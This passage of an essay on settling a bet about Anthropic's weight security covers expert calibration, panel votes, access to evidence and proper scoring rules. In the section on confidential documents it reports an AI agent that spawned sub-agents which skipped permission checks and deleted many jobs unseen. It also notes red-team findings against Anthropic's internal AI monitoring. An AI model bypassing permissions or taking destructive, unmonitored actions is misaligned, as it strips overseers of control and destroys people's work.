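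### Test the experts on known answers

Since career length is a poor guide, bettors might prefer to test candidates directly. Roger Cooke's classical model is a method for doing this and for combining the experts' answers:

1. An organiser writes the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and a set of seed questions from the same field. The organiser knows the answers to the seed questions, or will learn them, and the experts do not.
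2. Each expert answers every question with three numbers: a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The organiser gives each expert a calibration score. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck.
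4. The organiser also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Otherwise an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless.
5. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight. The organiser can set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.
6. The organiser averages the experts' probability distributions for the target questions, using the weights.

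For example, suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the truth would fall into the four bands 1, 9, 9 and 1 times on average. The first expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, which give her a calibration score of about 0.62. The second is overconfident, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, and scores about 0.006. Even if the second expert's narrower ranges give her twice the first's informativeness score, the first receives about 98% of the weight.

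The defence question suits this method because it defines "robust" by a number. Each expert would estimate the percentage of attempts that succeed at the weakest provider. The weighted average gives a probability that this percentage is 10% or less, which the bettors can compare with the 60% and 40% limits in the question.

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so picking one by reputation would usually have meant picking someone poorly calibrated. Weighting experts by their scores gave more accurate and more informative results overall than weighting them equally. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, score-weighted panels did better in all but one of the 33 studies. However, that comparison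 used the same seed questions used to set the weights, which favours the score-weighted panels. A fairer test would score the panels on the target questions once the answers were known, but researchers can rarely do that. Instead, they can set the weights using some of the seed questions and test the panels on the rest.

The method has a precedent in security. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* describes experts' estimates for 24 attack scenarios, which the researchers combined by Cooke's method. For the bet on Anthropic, the seed questions should concern cloud systems and insiders. A security-testing firm or a data-centre operator might supply answers from unpublished records to questions such as these:

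- In the firm's last 50 authorised tests of cloud systems, how many times did the testers reach their target in the time allowed?
- In how many of those tests did the defenders notice before the testers told them?
- In the operator's last review of access rights, what percentage of staff had permissions they no longer needed?
- In a given set of court cases about employees who stole trade secrets, how many months passed, at the median, between the theft and its discovery?

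Published results make weaker seed questions because an expert may remember the answer. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) made 1,223 attempts to break into machines with ready-made tools, and eight succeeded. This result would make a good practice question. Success also depends heavily on the attacker, since the skilled team at Baltic Cyber Shield succeeded in a third of its attempts.

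Seed questions have limits here. Court records leave out thieves whom nobody caught. An expert who knows typical clouds well may know nothing about a special arrangement between Anthropic and Amazon. Good scores on numerical questions also do not measure her hit rate or false-alarm rate. To measure the false-alarm rate, the bettors would need her to judge systems already known to be sound. If she wrongly called three out of ten unsound, their best estimate would be 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.65. The rates in these examples are therefore assumptions, and anyone who calculates with them should try several values.

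Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and it would be too much work for a bet of a few hundred dollars. A short set of seed questions could still identify candidates who are badly overconfident.

### One expert or three

A panel can be better evidence than one expert, if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three experts each have a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, and judge independently. The chance that at least two of them say "not robust" when the defences would fail is

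0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

When the defences would hold, it is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216.

If the three experts judge independently, their majority verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.972 / 0.216 = 4.5, compared with 3 for one expert. If they all make the same errors, they always vote together and the ratio stays at 3. If these two cases are equally likely, the ratio is about 3.6.

The vote count is more informative than the majority verdict alone. If the experts are independent, three votes for "not robust" have a likelihood ratio of 0.729 / 0.027 = 27. A two-to-one split for "not robust" has a ratio of 0.243 / 0.189, or about 1.3, which is weaker evidence than a single expert's verdict. A bet that pays on the majority treats both outcomes alike, so the bettors should publish the count if they want others to learn from the result.

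A majority vote corrects only occasional mistakes, so a panel doesn't help if its members raise false alarms more often than not. Suppose each expert condemns 99% of weak systems and 90% of sound ones. One such expert is 1.1 times as likely to condemn a weak system as a sound one. For the majority of three independent experts, that ratio is about 1.03, which is slightly worse.

Experts who know each other's work, read the same public documents and trained in the same places are likely to share errors. Discussion can add to these errors, as the two groups in the malware workshop showed, but it can also clear up misunderstandings. One participant there had misread the first question and changed their answer from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The panel could therefore discuss what the question means before anyone gives a view, then vote separately and in writing. The bettors also need a rule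 for the third possible answer. A simple one is that two matching votes for "robust" or "not robust" decide the bet, and any other result voids it.

### When majorities contradict each other

If one panel answers all three questions, its majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose each judge thinks that Anthropic broke its policy if the RSP covered the attacker and the defences would fail, and not otherwise. They vote as follows:

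| | Did the policy cover the attacker? | Would the defences fail? | Did Anthropic break the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the panel finds that Anthropic promised protection and failed to provide it, yet did not break its promise. Habryka could claim a win on the first two columns, and his opponent on the third. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

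The bettors can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which votes count. Under one rule, they find a breach if a majority says the policy covered the attacker and a majority says the defences would fail. Under the other, they count only the votes on whether there was a breach. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right about each of the first two questions, independently. If the policy covered the attacker and the defences would fail, the bettors would correctly find a breach 80% of the time under the first rule and 70% under the second. If the policy covered the attacker but the defences would hold, they would wrongly find a breach 9% of the time under the first rule and 7% under the second.

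The first rule therefore favours the accuser, but it lets lawyers answer the question about the text and engineers answer the question about the machines. Bettors who use a separate panel for each question have effectively chosen this rule. The second rule suits a single panel whose members all understand both subjects, if such people can be found.

### Pick the names

Habryka proposed an expert whom he and Kasten both trusted. The loser is more likely to accept a verdict from someone both sides agreed on, but each side can veto anyone whose opinion it knows and dislikes. They may end up with someone who has no opinions on the subject because she knows little about it. The men who bet on the mechanical lock settled on an arbiter who said he knew little about the field. A reluctant bettor can also stall by rejecting every name.

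In arbitration, parties often use a strike list. Starting with seven names, for example, the two sides take turns crossing one out until one remains. If both rank the candidates in the same order, from most to least likely to say "not robust", the middle candidate is left. This always produces a name and removes the extremes. But if the list leans one way, the middle candidate will too, so the two sides argue over who writes the list. Either side may also strike the best-informed candidate because her views are the easiest to predict.

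A random draw from an agreed pool prevents both sides from steering the final choice. It would also be a fair test of Habryka's belief that most people in the field agree with him. Suppose nine of the 12 people in a pool would say "not robust". One person drawn at random would give that verdict 75% of the time, and a panel of three would reach it by majority 87% of the time. The panel is more likely to reflect the pool's majority opinion, but that opinion is useful evidence about the defences only if the pool is well informed.

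The pool has to be large because many experts will decline. Murray and Quarks' team approached 43 experts to recruit nine. The organisers of the earlier workshop invited 20; 11 accepted, and seven answered every question. Those who accept may differ from those who refuse, for instance by having stronger views on AI companies.

Combining the three methods would work best for a bet like Habryka's. The two sides first agree on who qualifies: people who have secured or tested large data centres, have not taken a public position on this dispute, and do not depend on Anthropic, its providers or either bettor for income. Each side nominates ten such people and strikes three of the other's, which leaves 14. The bettors put the 14 in order using a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw on a date fixed in advance, and approach them in that order until three accept. At the acceptance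 rate in the larger study, 14 names would yield about three experts, so the bettors should also agree in advance whether one or two would be enough.

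## Give the expert evidence about the lab's defences

The panel's verdict can only be as good as its evidence, so after choosing the members, the bettors have to decide what to show them.

### Four levels of access

| What the expert has | What she can answer | What she has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| General public documents, such as industry standards and providers' descriptions of their own security | What protection cloud customers usually have | Whether Anthropic's arrangements differ from the usual ones |
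| Anthropic's own disclosures | Which attackers the company claims to withstand, and with which controls | How well the controls work, and what the company has withheld or overlooked |
| Confidential documents and interviews | Whether the defences would hold if everyone followed the design | Whether people do follow it |
| Tests of the live system | Whether particular defences stopped particular attempts | How they would do against other methods, at other providers or at another time |

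An expert who has only general documents can report what is usual in the field. She could test Habryka's belief about ordinary data centres, but she would be guessing about any extra defences Anthropic had arranged, as he and Kasten were.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has published more about weight security since Habryka made his offers. Version 3 of the RSP commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, and the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. According to the report, the company aims to protect the weights against largely the same attackers as in 2025, and again leaves out sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques. Anthropic writes that defending against these groups "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

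Anthropic gave a different reason in May 2025, when it argued that such insiders hardly changed the risk. In February it acknowledged that its security was not yet good enough to stop them. An expert can therefore treat it as settled that Anthropic does not claim to be robust against its own employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

The executive's team in the defence question is harder to place, because the report does not specify whether a provider's staff can be insiders. What the admission means for that team depends on the reading:

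- If only Anthropic's own people are insiders, the team consists of corporate spies, and Anthropic claims to protect the weights against them.
- If a provider's staff are insiders too, and being able to reach a machine counts as access to it, the team is out of scope and Anthropic has admitted that its defences fall short.
- If a provider's staff are insiders but only authorised access to the weights counts, as Karnofsky suggested, the team is in scope again, because nobody has authorised it to read them.

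Even if the team is out of scope, the admission does not show whether the defences would stop nine attempts out of ten, because Anthropic put no number on the shortfall.

The newer wording supports Karnofsky's broad sense of "insider" slightly more than the old wording did. In version 2.2, Anthropic attached the definition to the words "internal employees", which was a good argument for Habryka's reading. In the February report, the definition refers only to "insiders". In version 3.0 of the RSP, in a passage on what the whole industry should do, Anthropic writes of "malicious employees and other insiders", so by 2026 it was not using "insider" as a synonym for "employee". The other insiders may just be contractors, whom Anthropic mentions in the next paragraph. Wording from 2026 is also weak evidence of what Anthropic meant in 2025, so a judge answering the wording question should give it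 little weight.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques out of scope, and says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently defend against them. ai.rud.is doesn't mention Anthropic clarifying whether a provider's staff count as insiders. Anthropic also says theft is becoming harder to prevent, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is unevenly developed. This supports the decision to ask about the weakest provider, though an expert would still have to find out which one that is.

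Both reports describe the defences as they stood after 1 December 2025, the date in the model question. An admission of weakness in either report is therefore better evidence about December than a claim of strength. If Anthropic did not have a defence by February, it probably did not have it in December either, but a control it lists in August might have been added after December.

The February report also lists ten notable security controls, many of which govern Anthropic's own people and equipment. For instance, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, only approved software runs on staff devices, and people with special privileges have to prove their identity again every hour. Limits on outgoing network traffic make copying a model out slower and easier to notice. These controls matter a great deal against hackers and dishonest employees, but less against people who own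 the building and the machines. To assess the defences against those owners, the expert would look to the controls that Anthropic requires of its partners, which it summarised in a few lines in May 2025. In that earlier document Anthropic also counted attacks on cloud providers among the threats it had considered, but it was describing outsiders who break into a provider, not a provider whose management has turned hostile.

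A public list of controls is weak evidence. Suppose 95% of companies with sound defences would publish a list like this one, and so would 80% of companies with weak defences. Someone who initially thought the defences were equally likely to be sound or weak should, after reading the list, put the chance that they are sound at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. An expert may know the two percentages better than the bettors do, but the difference between them still limits how much she can learn from the list.

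She also has to allow for missing information. ai.rud.is reports that in August Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so a reader who sees a control described without a caveat cannot tell whether it has one. The expert needs the list of exceptions, but Anthropic has a good reason not to publish it, since it would help thieves.

A company also cannot disclose a gap that it has not noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records of what they would have caught, so nobody reviewed the traffic. Anthropic published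 the February report while the gap was open and did not consider these platforms in it. In August it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought.

The lapse concerned misuse of the models, not theft, and Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it reviewed the conversations. Anthropic had left outside vendors to vet their own staff, and by its own account many did so poorly. The lapse is still relevant to Habryka's argument because Anthropic's defence against a hostile insider at a compute provider also depends partly on someone else's vetting. However, Amazon and Google are very different from a data-labelling firm, and Anthropic had committed to holding its compute providers to controls equivalent to its own.

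The company also published all this itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic was not leaving out the worst, because it had revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. After such disclosures, an expert might reasonably put more trust in the rest of the company's account but less in its knowledge of its own systems.

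### Confidential documents and interviews

An expert who could read the companies' private records would no longer have to guess what Anthropic had negotiated. She should ask for:

- the security terms in Anthropic's contract with each provider;
- the number of people at each provider who can enter the relevant rooms, the number who can administer the machines, and the number who can read the weights;
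- every exception to the controls, with the dates on which it opened and closed;
- the findings of outside auditors and what the companies did about them;
- the unredacted text on weight security in the Risk Reports.

The head counts would replace the guesses that Habryka and Karnofsky exchanged about how many people the broad reading of "insider" excludes. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do. It also wrote that outside auditors of its early ASL-3 design had made important suggestions for improvement, but it did not publish those suggestions.

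Anthropic holds several security certificates that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. The expert should read the audit reports and check whether the auditors looked at machines in the providers' buildings. These auditors check a company against a general standard, and may never have asked whether its defences would stop a team sent by a provider's executive.

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. The expert should interview security staff at Anthropic and at the provider separately and ask both the same questions. She might learn, for example, that Anthropic's staff believe the provider cannot service a machine without telling them, while the provider's staff say they routinely service machines without notice.

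Anthropic showed METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, all the redacted text from its *2025 pilot risk report* and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer can therefore publish a judgement without publishing the confidential evidence behind it. The expert in a bet could do the same by giving a probability and general reasons, though a confidentiality agreement with the company also puts pressure on her.

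Even with documents and interviews, the expert has to guess how people behave on an ordinary day. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. An expert who had read only the design of the monitoring system could easily have missed the problem.

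### Tests of the live system

Testers who try to get past the defences can find problems that a description misses. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal use of AI, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. That system does not guard the weights against a compute provider. Anthropic also hires outside testers to attack its infrastructure, and their reports would be among the most useful documents an expert could obtain.

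A test that breaks through the defences is usually stronger evidence than one that fails. Suppose the panel is deciding whether the lab's defences stop 90% of attempts or only half. If testers make one attempt, failure is 1.8 times as probable (0.9 / 0.5) with the stronger defences, while success is five times as probable (0.5 / 0.1) with the weaker ones.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in ten would succeed, testers would have to fail 29 times in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. In the model question, the thieves have 90 days and $1 million for each attempt. Twenty-nine full attempts, one after another, could cost $29 million and take seven years.

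In practice testers try one layer of defence at a time, and the expert has to combine the results. Suppose there are three layers, and tests suggest that each stops 60% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, 6.4% of attempts (0.4³) get through all three, so the defences stop 93.6% and are robust against this team by the definition in the question. But a senior executive may be able to weaken several layers at once, for example by ordering the guards, the administrators and the people who review the logs to cooperate. If whatever gets the team past one layer gets it past all of them, the defences stop only 60% of attempts. The expert's verdict could depend on which of these cases is closer to the truth, and she cannot learn that from tests of separate layers.

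Testing this threat also requires approval from the provider's management, so the testers can only simulate a hostile executive, using one who has agreed to help them. They should tell as few of the provider's staff as possible, or they will be measuring how people behave when they know they are being watched. A test carried out now measures today's defences, so bettors who can arrange one should change the date in their question to match.

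Few bettors will be able to give the expert evidence about the lab's defences. Neither Anthropic nor its providers would be parties to a bet between Habryka and Kasten, and they have little reason to open their records or data centres for a few hundred dollars. The bettors should agree in advance whether, if the companies refuse, the panel will answer from public material or the bet will be void. The panel should infer little from a refusal, since a company with excellent defences would probably refuse too.

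### Reviewers who already have access

Bettors could wait for a reviewer to whom Anthropic has already given access, instead of seeking access themselves. Version 3.0 of the RSP requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic's leadership must also judge that its redactions prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow and conclude that the company is in effect marking its own work. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures for it exist. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic estimated that the speed of its research had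 less than doubled, which suggests that the first condition did not yet hold.

When a review does take place, the terms are good. Anthropic shows the reviewer everything except what the law or its own legal rights require it to withhold, and the reviewer must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days on both the reasoning and the redactions. But it requires expertise only in evaluating the dangerous capabilities and tendencies of AI models, not in security, so a reviewer could qualify without ever having secured a data centre.

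Later versions of the policy make a review of weight security easier to arrange. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, version 3.2, in effect since 29 April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request an outside review. The Trust also has to approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4 it can ask for a review of selected sections, in public or in private, though only a public review would be of much use for a bet. Anthropic can also divide a report among reviewers with different specialities, so a security expert could take the part on weights. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when The Next Web and thezvi wrote about it, and thezvi thought the Trust should request one next time at the latest.

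METR reviewed one section of the February report, on the risk that AI systems will automate research. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. With access to additional non-public material, METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic did not adequately support that claim, citing significant problems with the argument's rigour. The review did not cover weight security, so neither side can use it as evidence about the defences.

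It is still a useful precedent, because it shows that a reviewer with confidential access can disagree with Anthropic in public. It also illustrates the difference between finding an argument inadequate and finding its conclusion false, which a panel will need to keep in mind. An expert might think that Anthropic has not shown that its defences would hold against a provider's executive, and still put the chance that they would at 65%. Under the model wording she should then answer "robust". If she withheld that answer because Anthropic had not proved its case, she would be answering a question that the bettors did not ask.

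Other audits may not cover weight security at all. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures, but the reviewers don't look at results. Williams and Freund think the Risk Reports contain broadly what companies have to provide under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so filings under those rules may not tell an expert much more.

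New audit laws, or AI companies' promises to admit outside evaluators, would help the bettors only if the evaluators examined weight security, could inspect the providers' data centres and published their conclusions. Someone who joins a company to study how its models behave in training could work there for a year without learning who has physical access to the servers.

### Take the verdict

Whatever access the panel gets, the bettors can lose much of its value by asking for the answer carelessly. This procedure suits a panel of three:

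1. Each side puts its best evidence into a shared file, which closes on a fixed date. The bettors invite Anthropic and the providers to correct errors.
2. The experts discuss what the question means, without giving their views on the answer.
3. Each expert privately writes down her probability that the defences are robust against the team in the question, with her reasons.
4. An organiser circulates these answers without names, and the experts discuss them.
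5. Each expert privately writes a final probability and says what, if anything, changed her mind. The final answers decide the bet.

The first written answers record what each expert thought before she heard the others, so they are the closest the bettors will get to three independent opinions. The bettors should publish both rounds, since small changes can decide the bet. Suppose the experts start at 35%, 45% and 65%. Under the model wording, these count as "not robust", "cannot be determined" and "robust", and the bet is void because no two votes match. If the second expert lowers her figure to 38% after the discussion, two experts now answer "not robust" and whoever backed the defences loses. Someone who saw only the final vote would think the panel had found more evidence against Anthropic than it had.

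The written reasons should separate what the expert knows from what she has assumed. A good way to bring this out is to ask which document she most wanted and did not have, and how it would have changed her answer. Suppose an expert working from public material puts the chance that the defences are robust at 30%. She says that a contract with unusually strong protections would raise it to 80%, and an ordinary contract would lower it to 15%. These figures are consistent only if she gives the strong contract a chance of about 23%, since

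0.23 × 0.80 + 0.77 × 0.15 ≈ 0.30.

Her verdict is "not robust", but she estimates a nearly one-in-four chance that she would reverse it if she could read a single document. Another expert might also say 30% but add that no contract would change her estimate much, because she doubts that any terms can restrain a provider's own management. The bet would pay the same on either verdict, but the second would be much harder for Anthropic to overturn by disclosing more.

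### When an audit replaces the bet

A full audit would make a bet on the defence question unnecessary. The auditors would have to examine every provider, consider an attack ordered by a provider's own executive, and publish a conclusion clear enough to compare with the standard in the question. A panel reviewing the same evidence could add little. Before the auditors report, people could still bet on what they will find, relying on experts with far better access than private bettors could arrange.

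A panel would still be useful if Anthropic kept the audit confidential but let the panel's members read the report, because the public could learn something about the report from their probability. A bet on the whole accusation would also still need someone to judge the text of the RSP.

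## Set the odds and the stakes

After agreeing on the question, the panel and the evidence, each bettor has to estimate how likely the expert is to say "not robust". That estimate, not the bettor's opinion of the defences, determines which odds are worth offering or accepting.

### From the defences to the verdict

Let *p* now be a bettor's probability that the defences are not robust, and *q* the probability that the expert says "not robust". She can say it correctly about defences that would fail, or wrongly about defences that would hold. Adding the two chances gives

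*q* = hit rate × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*).

Suppose a critic puts *p* at 0.8 and someone who doubts the criticism puts it at 0.3. Both expect the expert to have a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. The critic's *q* is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78, and the doubter's is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.48.

The critic and the doubter are 50 percentage points apart on the defences but only 30 apart on the verdict, because the formula multiplies their disagreement by 0.6, the difference between the two rates. If the expert condemned 90% of weak systems and 80% of sound ones, they would be only five points apart on the verdict and would have little to bet on. A panel of three independent experts with the original rates would widen the 30-point gap. Its majority verdict would have a hit rate of 0.972 and a false-alarm rate of 0.216, so the critic's *q* would be 0.82 and the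 doubter's 0.44.

### Price the 2:1 offer

Suppose the critic makes Habryka's offer with one expert, staking $200 against the doubter's $100. By her own beliefs, she expects to gain

0.78 × $100 − 0.22 × $200 = $34.

By his, the doubter expects to gain

0.52 × $200 − 0.48 × $100 = $56.

The offer is therefore attractive to both, and more so to the doubter. The critic could have offered him less and still given him a reason to accept.

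The bettors split the expected gain evenly by basing the odds on the average of their two probabilities, 0.63. With $100 in the pot, the critic puts in $63 and the doubter $37. The critic expects to gain 0.78 × $37 − 0.22 × $63 = $15, and the doubter expects to gain 0.52 × $63 − 0.48 × $37 = $15.

The average works because it gives both bettors the same expected gain. The bet is like a contract that pays $1 if the expert says "not robust". The critic thinks it is worth 78 cents and the doubter 48, so if she buys it from him at 63 cents, each expects to gain 15 cents. With $300 in the pot, as in the 2:1 bet, she would stake $189 and he would stake $111, and each would expect to gain $45. The expected gains add up to $90 at either set of odds, so changing the odds only changes how the bettors divide that total.

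A participant in the discussion *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%* pointed out that there are other possible standards of fairness besides equal expected gains. The critic expects to gain $15 on a $63 stake, a return of 24%, while the doubter expects to gain the same amount on a $37 stake, a return of 41%. If they care about the return on their stakes, they might negotiate different odds.

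An answer of "cannot be determined" voids the bet, so the odds depend only on how likely the two decisive verdicts are relative to each other. Suppose a bettor gives "not robust" a 45% chance, "robust" 20% and "cannot be determined" 35%. She then thinks a decisive verdict has a 69% chance (0.45 / 0.65) of being "not robust". That is above the two-thirds chance she needs to break even at 2:1, so she can risk $200 to win $100 and expect to gain $5, even though she will probably not win the bet.

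### What the odds conceal

If the expected false-alarm rate is 0.7, someone whose *p* is 0.5 has a *q* of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.80, and expects to gain $40 by offering 2:1. Even someone certain that the defences would hold would have a *q* of 0.7 and expect to gain $10 at the same odds.

The table gives the lowest *p* at which a 2:1 offer breaks even, for a bettor who expects a hit rate of 0.9.

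| Expected false-alarm rate | Lowest *p* for a 2:1 offer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.7 | Any, including zero |

Someone who knows only the odds cannot tell which row applies. Two people who agree about the defences may also bet against each other because they disagree about the expert. If they disagree about the defences, they may still have nothing to bet on, because their *q* can be the same. For example, someone with a *p* of 0.2 who expects a false-alarm rate of 0.75 has a *q* of 0.78, the same as the critic's.

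The LessWrong post *Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields* addresses the same difficulty by proposing bets on the future consensus of physicists when no experiment can settle a question about quantum mechanics. The proposal assumes that both bettors roughly agree on how reliably physics finds the truth. A commenter replied that the odds each side should accept depend on that reliability.

The bettors can make their bet more informative by publishing *p* and both expected rates along with *q* before the panel reports. Readers could then check that the numbers are consistent and see whether the bettors disagree about Anthropic or about the expert, though the verdict cannot show whose *p* was right. Habryka gave part of this information when he wrote that most people in the field would agree with him, which is a prediction about the verdict.

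### A bet that rewards honest probabilities

Splitting the gain evenly lets each bettor profit by lying. If the critic claims a probability of 0.60 when she believes 0.78, the average falls to 0.54. With $100 in the pot, she now stakes $54 against $46 and expects to gain $24 instead of $15. The doubter's expected gain drops from $15 to $6. He has the same reason to overstate his probability.

A bet settled by squared error removes this temptation. It works as follows:

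1. The bettors agree on a scale, say $500, before either names a probability. This is the most that either can lose.
2. Each writes down a probability that the expert will say "not robust", assuming that she gives a decisive verdict, and seals it.
3. They open both envelopes and publish the numbers.
4. After the verdict, they count "not robust" as 1 and "robust" as 0. Each bettor's error is the distance between that number and the probability he or she wrote down.
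5. They square both errors. The less accurate bettor pays the other $500 times the difference.

If both bettors are honest, the result is:

| Verdict | Critic's squared error | Doubter's squared error | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not robust" | 0.22² = 0.0484 | 0.52² = 0.2704 | Doubter pays $111 |
| "Robust" | 0.78² = 0.6084 | 0.48² = 0.2304 | Critic pays $189 |

The critic therefore wins $111 or loses $189, and each side expects to gain $45. These are the same stakes as in the even split of a $300 pot. The formula sets the odds at the average of the two probabilities and makes the pot proportional to the difference between them. If the critic states a probability closer to the doubter's, she gets better odds on a smaller bet.

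To see why honesty pays, suppose that she believes *q* but reports *r*. Her report has no effect on the doubter's error, so she only has to keep her own small. She expects her squared error to be

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on her report, and the second term is zero only if she reports what she believes. Reporting 0.60 would reduce her expected gain by $500 × 0.18², or $16.20, from $45 to $28.80.

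A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that people expect to do best by stating their true probability. The squared-error bet pays the difference between two such scores. A LessWrong contributor derived it in *Even Odds* by requiring that neither bettor could gain by lying and that both expect the same profit. A commenter there gave an easily remembered version in which each person puts in the square of their surprise, and then they swap. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), any two-person bet with equal wagers must use a proper scoring rule if it strictly rewards honesty, treats both sides alike, pays out exactly what it takes in and varies smoothly with the reports.

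Bettors can reopen the loophole by changing the scale after they see the probabilities. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* works through such a case. If the critic has claimed 0.60, the stakes come to only $64.80 and $55.20. She might then say these sums are too small to bother with and propose multiplying them by 2.5. Her expected gain would then be $72, compared with $45 if she had been honest. The bettors should therefore refuse any change of scale after the first step.

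Bettors can be tempted to change the maximum, because the payments are usually much smaller. One person who had run such bets reported in a comment on *Even Odds* that two prominent participants refused to use the method again after their bet turned out smaller than they had expected. *Cheating at Bets* suggests setting the maximum at about four times the amount the bettors want to win or lose.

Others can join the bet, as long as they seal their probabilities too. In one version, each person receives $500 times the amount by which the others' average squared error exceeds their own. Without sealing, an onlooker who saw the critic's 0.78 and the doubter's 0.48 could report 0.63 and collect $11.25 whatever the verdict, without having any opinion about Anthropic. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which adapts such bets to language models, starts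 from a similar rule for people who wager different amounts, comparing each person's score with an average in which larger wagers count for more.

### Where honesty stops paying

The proof assumes that the bettors are risk-neutral, caring only about their average gain. Most people also dislike losing. If each bettor feels the loss of a dollar twice as strongly as the gain of one, the critic, who thinks the $1 contract is worth 78 cents, would pay at most 64 cents for it. The doubter, who thinks it is worth 48 cents, would sell it for no less than 65 cents. No price would suit them both, even though their probabilities for the verdict are 30 points apart.

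In the squared-error bet, a critic who felt this way and expected the doubter to write 0.48 would do best to write 0.64, because less money is at stake the closer her number is to his. Her report would then mix her belief about the verdict with her dislike of losing, and readers could not separate them. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* points out that one has to know everything that shapes a person's attitude to uncertainty before using a proper scoring rule to learn their beliefs. Smaller stakes help someone who worries about what a loss would do to her finances, but not someone who hates losing even $10.

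Pride can push the numbers in the other direction, because two people who have argued in public may care more about who wins than about $111. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* reports that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. For example, a critic who believes 0.78 but cares only about finishing ahead wants to be on the "not robust" side of the bet. If the doubter unexpectedly wrote 0.85, an honest 0.78 would put her on the other side, so writing 0.99 is safer.

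### The no-trade theorem

Each bettor expects to profit from the other, although one of them has to lose. This should make both suspicious, since the other person's willingness to bet may reflect something he or she knows. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions this suspicion prevents every bet that private information would otherwise encourage. The conditions are:

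- Before anyone received private information, the traders had no reason to trade, for instance because they had already made every deal that suited them.
- Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how to interpret evidence, even if they started with different opinions.
- It is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable. Each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

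Milgrom and Stokey illustrated the last condition with a small example, which is easy to adapt to this dispute. Suppose a provider's contract with Anthropic takes one of five forms, and both bettors know these probabilities:

| Contract | Chance of this contract | Chance of a "not robust" verdict under it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 75% |
| E | 25% | 20% |

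The actual contract is C. The critic's source told her it is C or D, so she puts the chance of "not robust" at two thirds. The doubter's source told him it is B or C, so he puts that chance at one third. They consider betting a dollar each at even odds, and given these probabilities, both should accept.

However, each also knows how precise the other's source is. The critic's can narrow the contract down to A or B, to C or D, or to E. The doubter's can narrow it down to A, to B or C, or to D or E. They can now reason as follows:

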